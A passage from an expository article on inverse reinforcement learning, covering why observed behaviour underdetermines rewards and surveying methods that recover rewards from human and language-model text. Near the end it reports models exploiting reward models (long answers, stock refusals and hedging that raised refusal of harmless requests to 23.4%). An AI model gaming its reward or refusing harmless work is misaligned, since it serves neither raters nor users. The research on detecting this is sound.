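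The size of c depends on the programming language. One could invent a language in which the single character 0 stands for the right pair, and the argument would fail in that language. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language reasonable if it can express these few operations briefly, as ordinary languages do. They concede that there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language, but whoever invented the special language would already have to know the right pair.

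They also conjecture, on informal grounds, that the sensible explanation is much more complex than the degenerate ones. A sensible pair has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for chocolate more than how much they would pay for wine, so the planner would need a separate figure for each. The policy doesn't contain all of this information, because people disagree about which actions are irrational. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and people differ over which choice is rational in the Allais paradox, a well-known puzzle about gambles. Armstrong and Mindermann add that thinkers have looked for a simple theory of human rationality for thousands of years without success, but this is weak evidence, since simple theories can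 be hard to find.

Even if the conjecture is false, the tie between a reward and its opposite is still a problem. More hopefully, the shortest program for a person's policy may run something like the person's real planner on something like their real reward. The program would then contain the information, but an observer would still need a way to recognise which step of the computation represents what the person wants, and program length does not provide one.

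### What an observer has to add

Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that learning what people want is hopeless. People constantly judge one another's wants and mistakes, and often agree. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity. These "normative assumptions", as Armstrong and Mindermann call them, are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and observation alone can't supply them.

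Fairly weak assumptions exclude the strangest pairs. If people usually pick what they prefer when the options are few and plain, the anti-greedy planner and −p are both wrong. If rewards depend on things like health and comfort, the woman's reward cannot be "whatever she does". The softmax rule is also a normative assumption, but a much stronger one, because it treats every departure from the best action as noise. The woman's mistake is not noise, since she repeats it each January. Armstrong and Mindermann hope to find assumptions of intermediate strength and learn the rest from data.

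Another approach is to learn a person's biases from tasks where the reward is known, such as a game with a prize. This gives a planner, a rule that maps each possible reward to behavior, which is then used where the reward is unknown. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a promising first attempt, in which a flexible planner starts out noisily rational and adapts to a systematically irrational agent. According to Skalse and Abate, Shah and colleagues (2019) learned the planner and the reward in separate steps and met significant practical difficulties. The approach also assumes that a person has the same biases in both kinds of task, but someone who plans carefully to win at chess may plan carelessly about their own health. Seeing the planner's output for a few known rewards does not determine its output for the rest.

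An observer could also ask the woman, who might say that she meant to exercise. But speaking is an action too, and an anti-rational speaker would report the opposite of what she wants. Her answer helps only if the observer assumes that people mostly report their wants truthfully. This assumption is much weaker than the softmax rule, but some answers can still be unreliable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite survey research in which changing the question order changed how people assessed their own values.

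### Which errors in the model matter

Any realistic behavioural model will be somewhat wrong. In their earlier paper on misspecification, Skalse and Abate work out which errors an observer can tolerate. Suppose the observer assumes one model while the person follows another. The assumed model is robust to this error if every reward the observer might infer is equivalent to the true one. They use two standards of equivalence: the rewards must rank all policies in the same order, or they need only share the same best policies.

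| What the observer gets wrong | What is still guaranteed |
|---|---|
| The temperature of a soft-optimal or Boltzmann-rational person | The ranking of all policies |
| The pattern of mistakes, if the observer assumes Boltzmann rationality and the person takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | The best policies |
| The discount factor | Nothing |
| The transition probabilities | Nothing |
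| Anything at all, if the observer assumes optimal behaviour | Nothing |

A wrong temperature only rescales the recovered reward. Skalse and Abate prove that this is the only error that preserves the whole ranking of policies under the two softmax models, and that it is harmless even if the person's temperature depends on the reward.

The second row covers many kinds of carelessness. Someone who takes a random action 10% of the time, however much is at stake, still takes the best action most often, so an observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality infers a reward whose best policy is correct. The woman at the gym fails the condition that the best action is the most frequent one if exercising is really best for her, because she usually does something else. Soft-optimal agents can also fail it, since the entropy bonus may draw them towards states with many options, so the two standard softmax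 models can't safely be substituted for each other.

Assuming the wrong discount factor can lead to errors in the inferred reward that go unnoticed for a long time. Suppose a person can have a payment worth 6 now or one worth 10 next week, and discounts by half each week. The later payment is worth 5 today, so with a temperature of 1 the person takes the earlier one 73% of the time. An observer who knows that the later payment is worth 10 but assumes γ = 0.9 concludes that the earlier one is also worth 10, because 10 − 0.9 × 10 = 1. The two errors cancel, so the observer predicts the person's choice probabilities correctly as long as the offer stays the same. If both payments are due next week, the observer predicts an even split, but the person takes the larger payment 88% of the time.

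Skalse and Abate's negative results hold for any error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities, however small. Like the results on transfer, they rule out a general guarantee, but a particular algorithm may do better. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021), in which wrong behavioural models caused large errors in the inferred reward, but more accurate models reduced them. They also cite Freedman and colleagues (2020), who found that being wrong about which options a person had can be catastrophic.

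### People who are short-sighted, still learning or misinformed

Several recent papers develop better models of human behaviour, which should reduce misspecification. The papers also show that an accurate model can still leave much about the reward undetermined.

Behavioural research suggests that people discount hyperbolically, giving a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kt) instead of γ^t. In Skalse and Abate's gym example, k = 1 and the rewards are −1 for buying the membership, −16 for exercising, 30 for the results and 0 for going home. On the day of purchase, buying the membership and then exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the person buys it. At the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she goes home. Exponential discounting is the only kind that never causes such reversals.

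A quite different reward produces the same behaviour even if the observer knows exactly how the person discounts future rewards, that she fails to foresee her change of mind, and that her choices follow the softmax rule.

| | Wants to be fit | Enjoys buying |
|---|---|---|
| Buying the membership | −1 | 1 |
| Exercising | −16 | −1 |
| Results of exercising | 30 | 0 |
| Value of buying on the day | 1 | 1 |
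| Value of exercising once at the gym | −1 | −1 |
| Best plan with γ = 0.9 | Buy and exercise | Buy and go home |

With either reward, she buys a membership 73% of the time and then exercises 27% of the time. A consistent planner with γ = 0.9 would exercise under one reward and go home under the other. Skalse and Abate prove that this problem arises for any true reward in nearly every environment where episodes end within a fixed number of steps. Another reward always fits the same behaviour but gives an exponential discounter a different optimal policy. They leave open only the case where γ equals the weight that the person gives to the next step. So even an observer who knows exactly how a person is inconsistent may be unable to tell what the person would do if they were consistent.

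How far ahead people look may also vary from moment to moment. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, modified AIRL to allow for this. Their version trains several policies on one shared reward. Each policy credits an action with the rewards that follow within a set number of steps, which differs between policies, and estimates the rest. Another network mixes the policies according to the current state. They tested it on 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 driving on a simulated highway. On held-out episodes, it correctly predicted 65% of pedestrians' actions and 72% of drivers' actions, compared with 55% and 63% for standard AIRL. Behavioural cloning, which uses no reward, reached 69% and 79%.

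The predictions improved, but the reward changed little. The two versions' rewards had an average correlation of about 0.75 for pedestrians and 0.86 for drivers, not far below the correlation between repeated runs of the same version. This suggests the reward is stable, but both versions share most of their assumptions, so they could share an error.

The learned reward favoured walking forward over standing still in all ten combinations of road zone and distance to the nearest car, although the participants more often stood still in six of them. This disagreement may only show that training stopped short of the ideal, because Kim and colleagues removed the shaping term from their version of AIRL, and without it an ideal discriminator ranks the actions in each state by how often the participants chose them. The disagreement need not mean that the participants wanted to cross but held back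 out of caution.

A person who is still learning poses another problem, because early choices reflect ignorance as well as taste. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) gives the example of a viewer who tries many genres of film before discovering a love of thrillers. In one of the paper's models, the viewer's average shortfall from the best choice shrinks towards zero. An observer can then find the viewer's favourite by assuming that the latest choice is the best one. Over the whole period, the observer's total shortfall is at most 1 more than the viewer's. But no algorithm can reliably learn how much better thrillers are than comedies, because the viewer may settle on thrillers whether the difference is large or small.

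In the other model, the viewer keeps choosing by the softmax rule while her estimates approach the truth. The observer can then infer the sizes of the rewards from how often she makes each choice, once he fixes their sum.

People can also be wrong about the world. A driver may avoid a shortcut because she believes it is clear only one day in four, when it is clear three days in four. If a clear shortcut is worth 3 to her, a blocked one −1 and the main road 1, she expects an average of 0 from the shortcut and takes the main road 73% of the time. An observer who uses the real frequencies, and knows what a blocked road costs her, mistakes her false belief for a preference and concludes that a clear shortcut is worth only 0.33 to her. A navigation system with this reward would keep her on the main road, although she would gain by taking the shortcut.

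Rational expectations, the usual assumption that people's beliefs match the actual probabilities, rules out such mistakes. Rawat and Rust consider this a strong assumption, and note that an observer who already knows the reward can infer the beliefs instead. They describe a study of professional tennis players by Anderson and colleagues (2025). A server plainly wants to win the game, so the researchers set the reward to 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and inferred what the players believed about where to aim their serves. Few decisions outside sport have such an obvious reward.

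### Three uses of a recovered reward

How much the ambiguity matters depends on what the observer uses the reward for. If the goal is to predict a person's behaviour in a familiar setting, nearly every kind of ambiguity is harmless. The observer can use any reward in the class, or any of the five planner-reward pairs, as long as each reward stays with its own planner. Even the wrong discount factor did no harm while the two payments stayed the same. The observer can also predict behaviour without a reward, as behavioural cloning did successfully on the road-crossing data.

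Predicting behaviour in a new setting tolerates less ambiguity. The rewards in the class have to lead to the same predictions there, and the observer has to be able to foresee how the person's biases and beliefs will carry over. But the observer still doesn't need to know whether the reward is R or −R. An observer who believes that the woman wants to be unfit, and that she plans for the opposite of what she wants, will predict her behaviour at a new gym as well as one who believes that she wants to be fit and plans for that. An observer can therefore predict her behaviour correctly, even in new settings, and be completely wrong about what she wants.

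Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove that an observer can't always predict an agent's choices in a new environment, even after seeing how much utility each decision brings in the original one. Their agents are AI systems that act on an internal causal model, which correctly predicts the effects of their decisions in the original environment. In one example, the agent chooses between two treatments. One always works for the 40% of patients who have a certain blood pressure, while the other works for half of those patients. A new drug then gives every patient that blood pressure. The old data don't show how the remaining 60% would respond at the new blood pressure, so the agent may believe anything about them. The advantage it expects from the first treatment could be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8, so the observer can't rule out either choice.

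Bellot and colleagues give an exact condition for ruling out a decision. With the same success rates, the observer could exclude the worse treatment if more than two thirds of the patients originally had that blood pressure. If the agent learns only that something about the patients has changed, but not how, the observer cannot rule out any decision from the agent's past behaviour. These limits assume an agent that reliably maximises expected utility. They are stricter for an agent that does so only approximately, as people do at best.

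Ambiguity in the reward matters most when a machine acts on the person's behalf. Potential shaping and a wrong scale are still harmless if the machine works in the original environment. But the machine should not copy the woman's planner, since her planner keeps her from exercising. It has to separate her reward from her planner, and her behaviour alone is not enough to do this. A machine that used the greedy pair would buy her a membership and drive her home, and one that used −R would work against her. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that the separation could also help identify manipulation, since a machine may be manipulating people if it steers them into situations where their own choices serve their reward badly.

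The same model can produce both predictions and claims about what is good for people. Rawat and Rust describe a model by Gillingham and colleagues (2022), fitted to car ownership in Denmark, where the tax on new cars has long been among the highest in the world. According to the model, lowering the tax on new cars and raising the one on petrol would increase revenue, cut carbon dioxide emissions and make most citizens better off. If Denmark made the change, anyone could check the revenue and emissions forecasts against the outcome. The welfare forecast also needs premise 4, because it counts people as better off when they get more of the reward that explains their choices.

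### Preference, intention and value

Suppose the observer has found the right planner and the right reward for the woman at the gym. At the door, she prefers to go home. When she bought the membership, she intended to exercise. She may also value her health, in the sense that she judges her own conduct by it and regrets the habit. Her preference, intention and value all differ, although her reward function has stayed the same.

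Skalse and Abate describe three ways in which someone with her reward might plan. A resolute person keeps to the original plan and exercises. A naive person buys the membership but goes home. A sophisticated person foresees the change of mind and doesn't buy it. They point out that when preferences change over time, none of these policies is unambiguously better than the others. R can't settle whether a machine should urge her to exercise, because the same R ranks exercising higher on the day she buys the membership and going home higher on the day she arrives. Someone has to decide which of her judgements should count, which is another normative assumption.

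Her regret is evidence about which judgement she would endorse, but it is also ambiguous. She may regret not exercising, or she may regret wasting money on a membership that she never seriously wanted to use. Inferring her values directly from her actions is no safer, because people can fail to reach an achievable goal without wanting to fail. Armstrong and Mindermann make this criticism of the economic idea of revealed preference, which assumes that people choose what they want.

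*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) tries to represent values explicitly. It starts from a list of named values and gives each a reward function that measures how well an action in a given state fits that value. An agent's value system is a set of weights on these functions. The method learns the functions and the weights from comparisons and demonstrations, in simulations of firefighting and of route choice in a city.

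This makes a learned reward much easier to interpret, since an observer can see that a driver's weights favour one named value over another. It doesn't establish premise 4, however, because the model assumes that the agent acts mainly on its values. If the model were applied to the woman at the gym, with comfort and health as the named values and no allowance for how she discounts, it would put a heavy weight on comfort and so record the habit she regrets as a value she holds.

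Intentions are also hard to infer from behaviour, because they depend on what the agent thinks would have happened otherwise. Bellot and colleagues say that an agent intends to be fair if it believes its decisions would have turned out equally well for the same people had they belonged to a different group, such as another gender. Suppose its decisions succeed for 60% of one group. Its behaviour is consistent with a belief that the same people would have had any success rate from 0% to 100% as members of the other group. An observer who sees only the agent's behaviour can therefore never show that it intended to be unfair, or that it came close to intending to be fair.

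## Rewards recovered from the text of people and language models

Researchers also treat text as behaviour, inferring rewards from the example answers people write for language models and from the answers the models write after training. A language model produces one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the model is the policy. Each token leads to exactly one next state, and the episode ends when the answer does. Most of this work uses no discounting, so γ = 1.

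### What an answer's probability reveals

When engineers train a language model on a reward, they usually penalise it for departing from a reference model, such as the same model before this training. With β for the strength of the penalty, the trained model π maximises the average of

r(x,y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

over its answers y to a prompt x. If the reference picked every token equally often, this would be the entropy bonus of earlier sections, apart from a constant per token. The solution is again a softmax, and solving it for the reward gives

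r(x,y) = β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's answers to the prompt x, so it is the same for every answer to x. An observer who knows β and can compute both models' probabilities can therefore work out each answer's reward up to a constant that depends on the prompt.

*2D-DPO* (2024) derives the same result token by token. In each state,

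β log( π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ) = r(s,a) + V(s') − V(s)

which is the token's reward plus potential shaping, with V as the potential. Along a complete answer the values cancel, except for the value of the prompt, and that value equals β log Z(x).

Suppose the response to a prompt is a two-word verdict on a film, and each word is one token. The first word is "very" or "rather", the second is "good" or "dull", and the reference model gives each option probability one half. After training, the model starts with "very" 80% of the time and follows it with "good" 90% of the time. After "rather", it still produces "good" and "dull" equally often. With β = 1, the log-ratios are as follows.

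| Answer | Reference model | Trained model | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| very good | 25% | 72% | 1.06 |
| very dull | 25% | 8% | −1.14 |
| rather good | 25% | 10% | −0.92 |
| rather dull | 25% | 10% | −0.92 |

The reward for "very good" must have been 1.97 higher than the reward for "rather good". But adding 10 to the rewards of all four answers would have produced the same trained model. If training did not change the probabilities of the answers to a second prompt, their log-ratios are all zero, and their rewards could all have been 10 or all −10. A log-ratio of 1.06 for an answer to one prompt and 0 for an answer to another is therefore no evidence that the first answer had a higher reward.

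Credit for single tokens is even less determined. Every unfinished text is a state with its own potential, so one can move credit between "very" and the word that follows it without changing which policy is optimal.

| Way of assigning credit | "very" | "good" after "very" | "dull" after "very" | Total for "very good" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio of each token | 0.47 | 0.59 | −1.61 | 1.06 |
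| All credit on the last token | 0 | 1.06 | −1.14 | 1.06 |
| One extra point for "very" | 1.47 | −0.41 | −2.61 | 1.06 |

In the last row, "good" has a negative reward, although the trained model chooses it nine times out of ten. The difference of 2.20 between the rewards of "good" and "dull" is the same in every row, because the answer ends with that word and no later token's reward could offset a change in the difference. In a long answer, only the reward differences between candidates for the final token are fixed in this way.

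Training on human comparisons leaves the reward ambiguous in the same way. *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO, 2023) trains a model directly on raters' choices between two answers to the same prompt, so the prompt constant cancels. The method in effect selects the reward for which that constant is zero. *From r to Q* (2024) extends the result to tokens. All shaped versions of a token reward predict the same preferences, provided both answers start from the same prompt and run to the end. Comparisons of unfinished answers would supply some of the missing evidence, as comparisons of fragments did for the corridor.

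A token's log-ratio can be useful even if it isn't the token's reward. If all the reward arrives at the end, the sum of the log-ratios so far equals the rise in value since the prompt, and the 0.47 for "very" is the rise in value from adding that word. *TreeBoN* (2024) uses such sums to guide a search through partial answers. The log-ratios also change during training. *Se-DPO* (2026) reports that the ranking of tokens by the size of their log-ratios gradually approaches the final ranking, but the overlap among the top fifth of tokens remains limited.

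### Fine-tuning as reward learning

Supervised fine-tuning is behavioural cloning applied to text: it trains a pretrained model to give high probability to every token of the example answers. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, prove that it is also a special case of IRL. They start from IQ-Learn, whose objective adds up Q(s,a) − V(s') along each demonstration and subtracts the value of the prompt. Each s' is the next step's s, so without discounting or a penalty on the reward, the objective becomes the sum of Q(s,a) − V(s). This sum is the log-probability of the demonstrated tokens, which supervised fine-tuning maximises.

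The implied reward is log π(a|s), up to shaping, which is Rawat and Rust's "trivial estimator". The equivalence therefore gives no information about the writers' aims.

Li and colleagues also prove that the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the policy. The proof needs a strongly convex penalty on the reward, which the fine-tuning result leaves out. It also assumes that the policy matches the expert exactly at the saddle point. The slope of the penalty must then be zero at the saddle point's reward, and a strongly convex penalty has zero slope at only one reward. With the penalty ½ Σ r², for example, the theorem's "true" reward is zero everywhere, for every expert.

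Log-probabilities are never positive, so an agent that maximises their sum learns to write short answers. Li and colleagues therefore subtract the log-probability under a checkpoint saved halfway through fine-tuning, and use the difference as each token's reward in a further round of reinforcement learning. They tested this on four pretrained models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, using 100,000 demonstrations from the Open-Orca dataset. With GPT-4o as the judge, the new models' answers beat those of the fine-tuned models 55% to 67% of the time on three sets of prompts. Without the checkpoint, the win rate fell to between 40% and 51%. Putting the value terms back into each token's reward lowered the win rate by 2 to 9 percentage points, even though those terms cancel along a complete answer. Rewards that are equivalent in theory can therefore give quite different results when used for training.

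This is evidence of better behaviour, as GPT-4o judges it. The main experiments have no known reward to compare with the recovered one. In one example, Li and colleagues changed a correct overtime rate of 1.2 to 2.2 in the solution to a pay problem, and the wrong digit received a low reward. But the wrong digit is also improbable, so the example doesn't show whether the reward measures correctness or is just a good estimate of what usually comes next. Their guarantee that gains on the recovered reward carry over to the true one is weak for long answers, because it subtracts twice the answer's length times the largest error per token. For 500 tokens and an error of 0.01, that is 10 points of reward.

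### A critic that compares answers

GAIL's game between a policy and a classifier also has a version for text. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) trains models to reason in subjects where no program can check the answer. These subjects have plenty of example answers, but the examples seldom include the reasoning behind them. Computing the probability of an answer would require summing over every line of reasoning that might have led to it, which is infeasible, so the paper uses IRL instead.

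In RARO, the method of Cai and colleagues, one language model serves as both policy and critic. The policy reasons and then answers a question. The critic reasons about the policy's answer and an expert's, then either picks the one it judges to be the expert's or declares a tie. The policy receives a reward of 1 if the critic picks its answer and 0.6 for a tie. Cai and colleagues first considered a critic that judges one answer at a time, as GAIL's discriminator does, but its judgments become a noisy signal once the policy matches the expert. They show the critic old answers as well as new ones, because otherwise the policy cycles through tricks that the critic has forgotten, much as AIRL's discriminator forgets early mistakes.

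The experiments used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters.

| Task and model size | Supervised fine-tuning | Best method without a checker | RARO | Training with a checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown: reach 24 from four numbers (1.5B) | 40.7% | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath: general mathematics (7B) | 42.3% | 49.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poems preferred to the original poem (7B) | 5.9% | 5.9% | 25.0% | None exists |

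The third column leaves out RARO itself, and GPT-5 judged the poems. These figures mostly show good behaviour, but another test bears on the reward. Cai and colleagues had the 7B policy write 16 answers to each DeepMath problem and let the critic choose among them in a knockout tournament. Accuracy rose from 57.8% to 68.4%, so the critic's choices agree to a useful degree with the correct answers.

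That is still far from a statement of what the experts valued. In one analysis of the training, the share of pairs the critic rated as ties settled at about 70%, and a tie gives the policy the same reward regardless of what it wrote. Cai and colleagues also note that the critic may prefer very different answers at different stages of training. They could not extract a compact, stable set of criteria from its written explanations, and they leave this as an open problem.

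### Testing against a reward that researchers already know

Unlike a writer's true reward, the reward used to train a language model is sometimes available. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model trains on the reward model's scores. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tries to reconstruct those scores from answers the language model gave before and after training. For each prompt, a separate network receives one answer from the trained model and four from the earlier one, and learns to give the trained model's answer the highest score. The ideal score is the log-ratio from the formula above, plus an arbitrary constant that can differ between prompts.

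They tested this on Llama-2-7B with each of five existing reward models. The rank correlation between reconstructed and actual scores was between 0.81 and 0.89. Their introduction gives 0.89 as the minimum, but only one of the five reached it. The two scores ranked a pair of answers in the same order 84% to 88% of the time. This is real evidence of agreement with a known reward, but the conditions were favourable because the trained model came from the same process that the method assumes.

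They also retrained the earlier model on the reconstructed reward. GPT-4 preferred the result to the original trained model in 46% to 49% of comparisons, close to an even split. But DPO, which learned from the same two models' answers without a separate reward network, came slightly closer in a direct comparison, at 49.6% against 48.1%. Reproducing the behaviour is therefore the weaker of the two tests. A separate network may still have an advantage over reading scores from a model's own probabilities. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) shows that training can lower the implied reward of an answer that means the same as a preferred one but shares few tokens with it.

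Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, ran a similar test on models with 135 to 410 million parameters. They trained the models to write less toxic text, using a public toxicity classifier as the known reward. For each model, they collected 20,000 pairs of answers, one written before this training and one after. Their method puts extra weight on "failures", the pairs that the recovered reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. The table gives some results for the largest model. A higher classification score (AUC) is better, and a smaller distance means closer agreement with the known reward after adjusting for scale and shift.

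| Method | Classification score | Distance from the known reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard maximum entropy IRL | 0.885 | 0.709 |
| Failures found with the help of true labels | 0.909 | 0.628 |
| Failures found from the reward's own margins | 0.922 | 0.822 |

The variant that classified best learned a reward further from the true one than standard IRL did. Patel and colleagues write that this variant had the smallest distance, but their figures show otherwise. When they trained a model on a failure-aware reward, about 6% of its answers were toxic, compared with 9% for standard IRL and 4% for the true reward. From the classification scores and toxicity rates alone, a reader would conclude that the failure-aware method had recovered the reward more accurately than standard IRL.

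### Rewards written as code

A reward represented by a neural network is hard to inspect even when it is accurate. In GRACE, a method by Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026), a language model writes the reward as a Python program. The model receives states from expert and random behaviour and proposes several programs. A search keeps the programs that best separate the two kinds of state, by AIRL's measure, and the model revises them based on their worst errors. The tasks are grid worlds, simulated robots and a phone's clock app, so the only text is the reward program and the description of the phone's screen.

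With eight demonstrations per task, an agent trained on a single GRACE reward program for all the grid tasks succeeded 92% of the time. The success rate was 95% with the true reward and 31% with GAIL, which had 2,000 demonstrations per task. On the simulated humanoid, however, GAIL did better than GRACE.

The program for setting a timer gives its full reward of 100 once the right digits are on the screen, whether or not the timer is running. Because the reward is written as code, a reader can see this at once and ask whether the user wanted a running timer. In another task, the agent had to open two doors in a given order, and GRACE often proposed programs that ignored the order. Sapora and colleagues acknowledge that demonstrations alone can lead the method to misinterpret an agent's intent. Adding an example of the wrong order fixes the mistake, as they point out, but someone has to know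 that the order matters in order to add it.

The program for Hopper, the one-legged robot, is less informative. It refers to the robot's measurements only by number, and its comments explain the terms by what is typical of expert states. One comment wrongly describes a bonus for negative values of feature 0, but the line below it subtracts reward for them. A value of −1 changes the total by −2.5, and a value of +1 changes it by −2. Even so, the robot trained on this kind of reward scored 2,143 on average, against 2,212 for the true reward.

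### Replies to the ambiguity objection

Even a correct and readable program is one of a class of rewards that explain the same behavior, as "wants G" and "dislikes waiting" both do in the corridor. Researchers working on these methods have responded to this ambiguity in different ways.

Li and colleagues rely on shaping being harmless. This assumption is more reasonable for text than it was for robots, because adding a token to a text has the same result everywhere. In Fu and colleagues' example, a shaped reward failed when destinations were swapped. That cannot happen within a single response, but it can once the outcome depends on a user's reply or on a tool that the model operates. The assumption also applies only to training, so it doesn't help anyone who wants to know which words the writer cared about.

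Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that several rewards can produce the same policy, but say they don't need the exact one. They want an objective that explains how training changed the model and breaks down into features an auditor can examine. This reasoning holds for comparing answers to one prompt, because the differences in reward between them are determined. It is less reliable for interpreting the features. For instance, a feature that is equally active on every answer to a medical question could have any weight without changing which answer gets the highest reward, so its apparent importance may be an accident of how the network was trained.

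Patel and colleagues claim to reduce the ambiguity itself. They prove that requiring a larger margin on the failures leaves a strictly smaller set of possible rewards. In the linear setting of the proof, however, the larger margin only restricts the scale of the rewards. If the required margin rises from 0.8 to 1.6, doubling any reward in the old set puts it in the new one, so every ranking that was possible before is still possible. The larger margin also adds no new observations. The variant that moved closer to the known reward was the one that used true labels, which did provide new information.

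### Writers, raters and the training process

Suppose raters want accurate answers, but a reward model trained on their choices gives 1 point for accuracy and half a point for each extra paragraph. A language model trained on these scores writes long answers. A perfect reconstruction of the reward from those answers would include the half point per paragraph, so it would match the reward used in training but not what the raters want.

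IR³ is meant to find such discrepancies. Beigi and colleagues split the reconstructed score into features and look for those that are unusually active in answers that earned high scores by exploiting the reward model. In one case, the suspicious features included stock refusals and hedging phrases, and penalising them cut the rate at which the model refused harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%. But the method needs about 100 to 500 examples that people have already labelled as exploits. The reconstruction shows only what the training rewarded, so the labels must supply the judgement about what the raters wanted, as normative assumptions do for Armstrong and Mindermann.

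The intent behind demonstrations would be that of their writers, usually many people. If 80% of writers always answer formally and 20% always answer casually, a model fine-tuned on their answers has the same implied reward as the earlier 80/20 expert, although none of the writers has that preference.

Open-Orca includes demonstrations from language models, and GPT-5 wrote the expert solutions for Countdown. At best, a reward recovered from such data would describe the habits those models acquired in their own training. In Cai and colleagues' poetry experiment, human poets wrote the poems, but GPT-5 later wrote a prompt for each one, so the policy learned to answer requests that the poets had never received.
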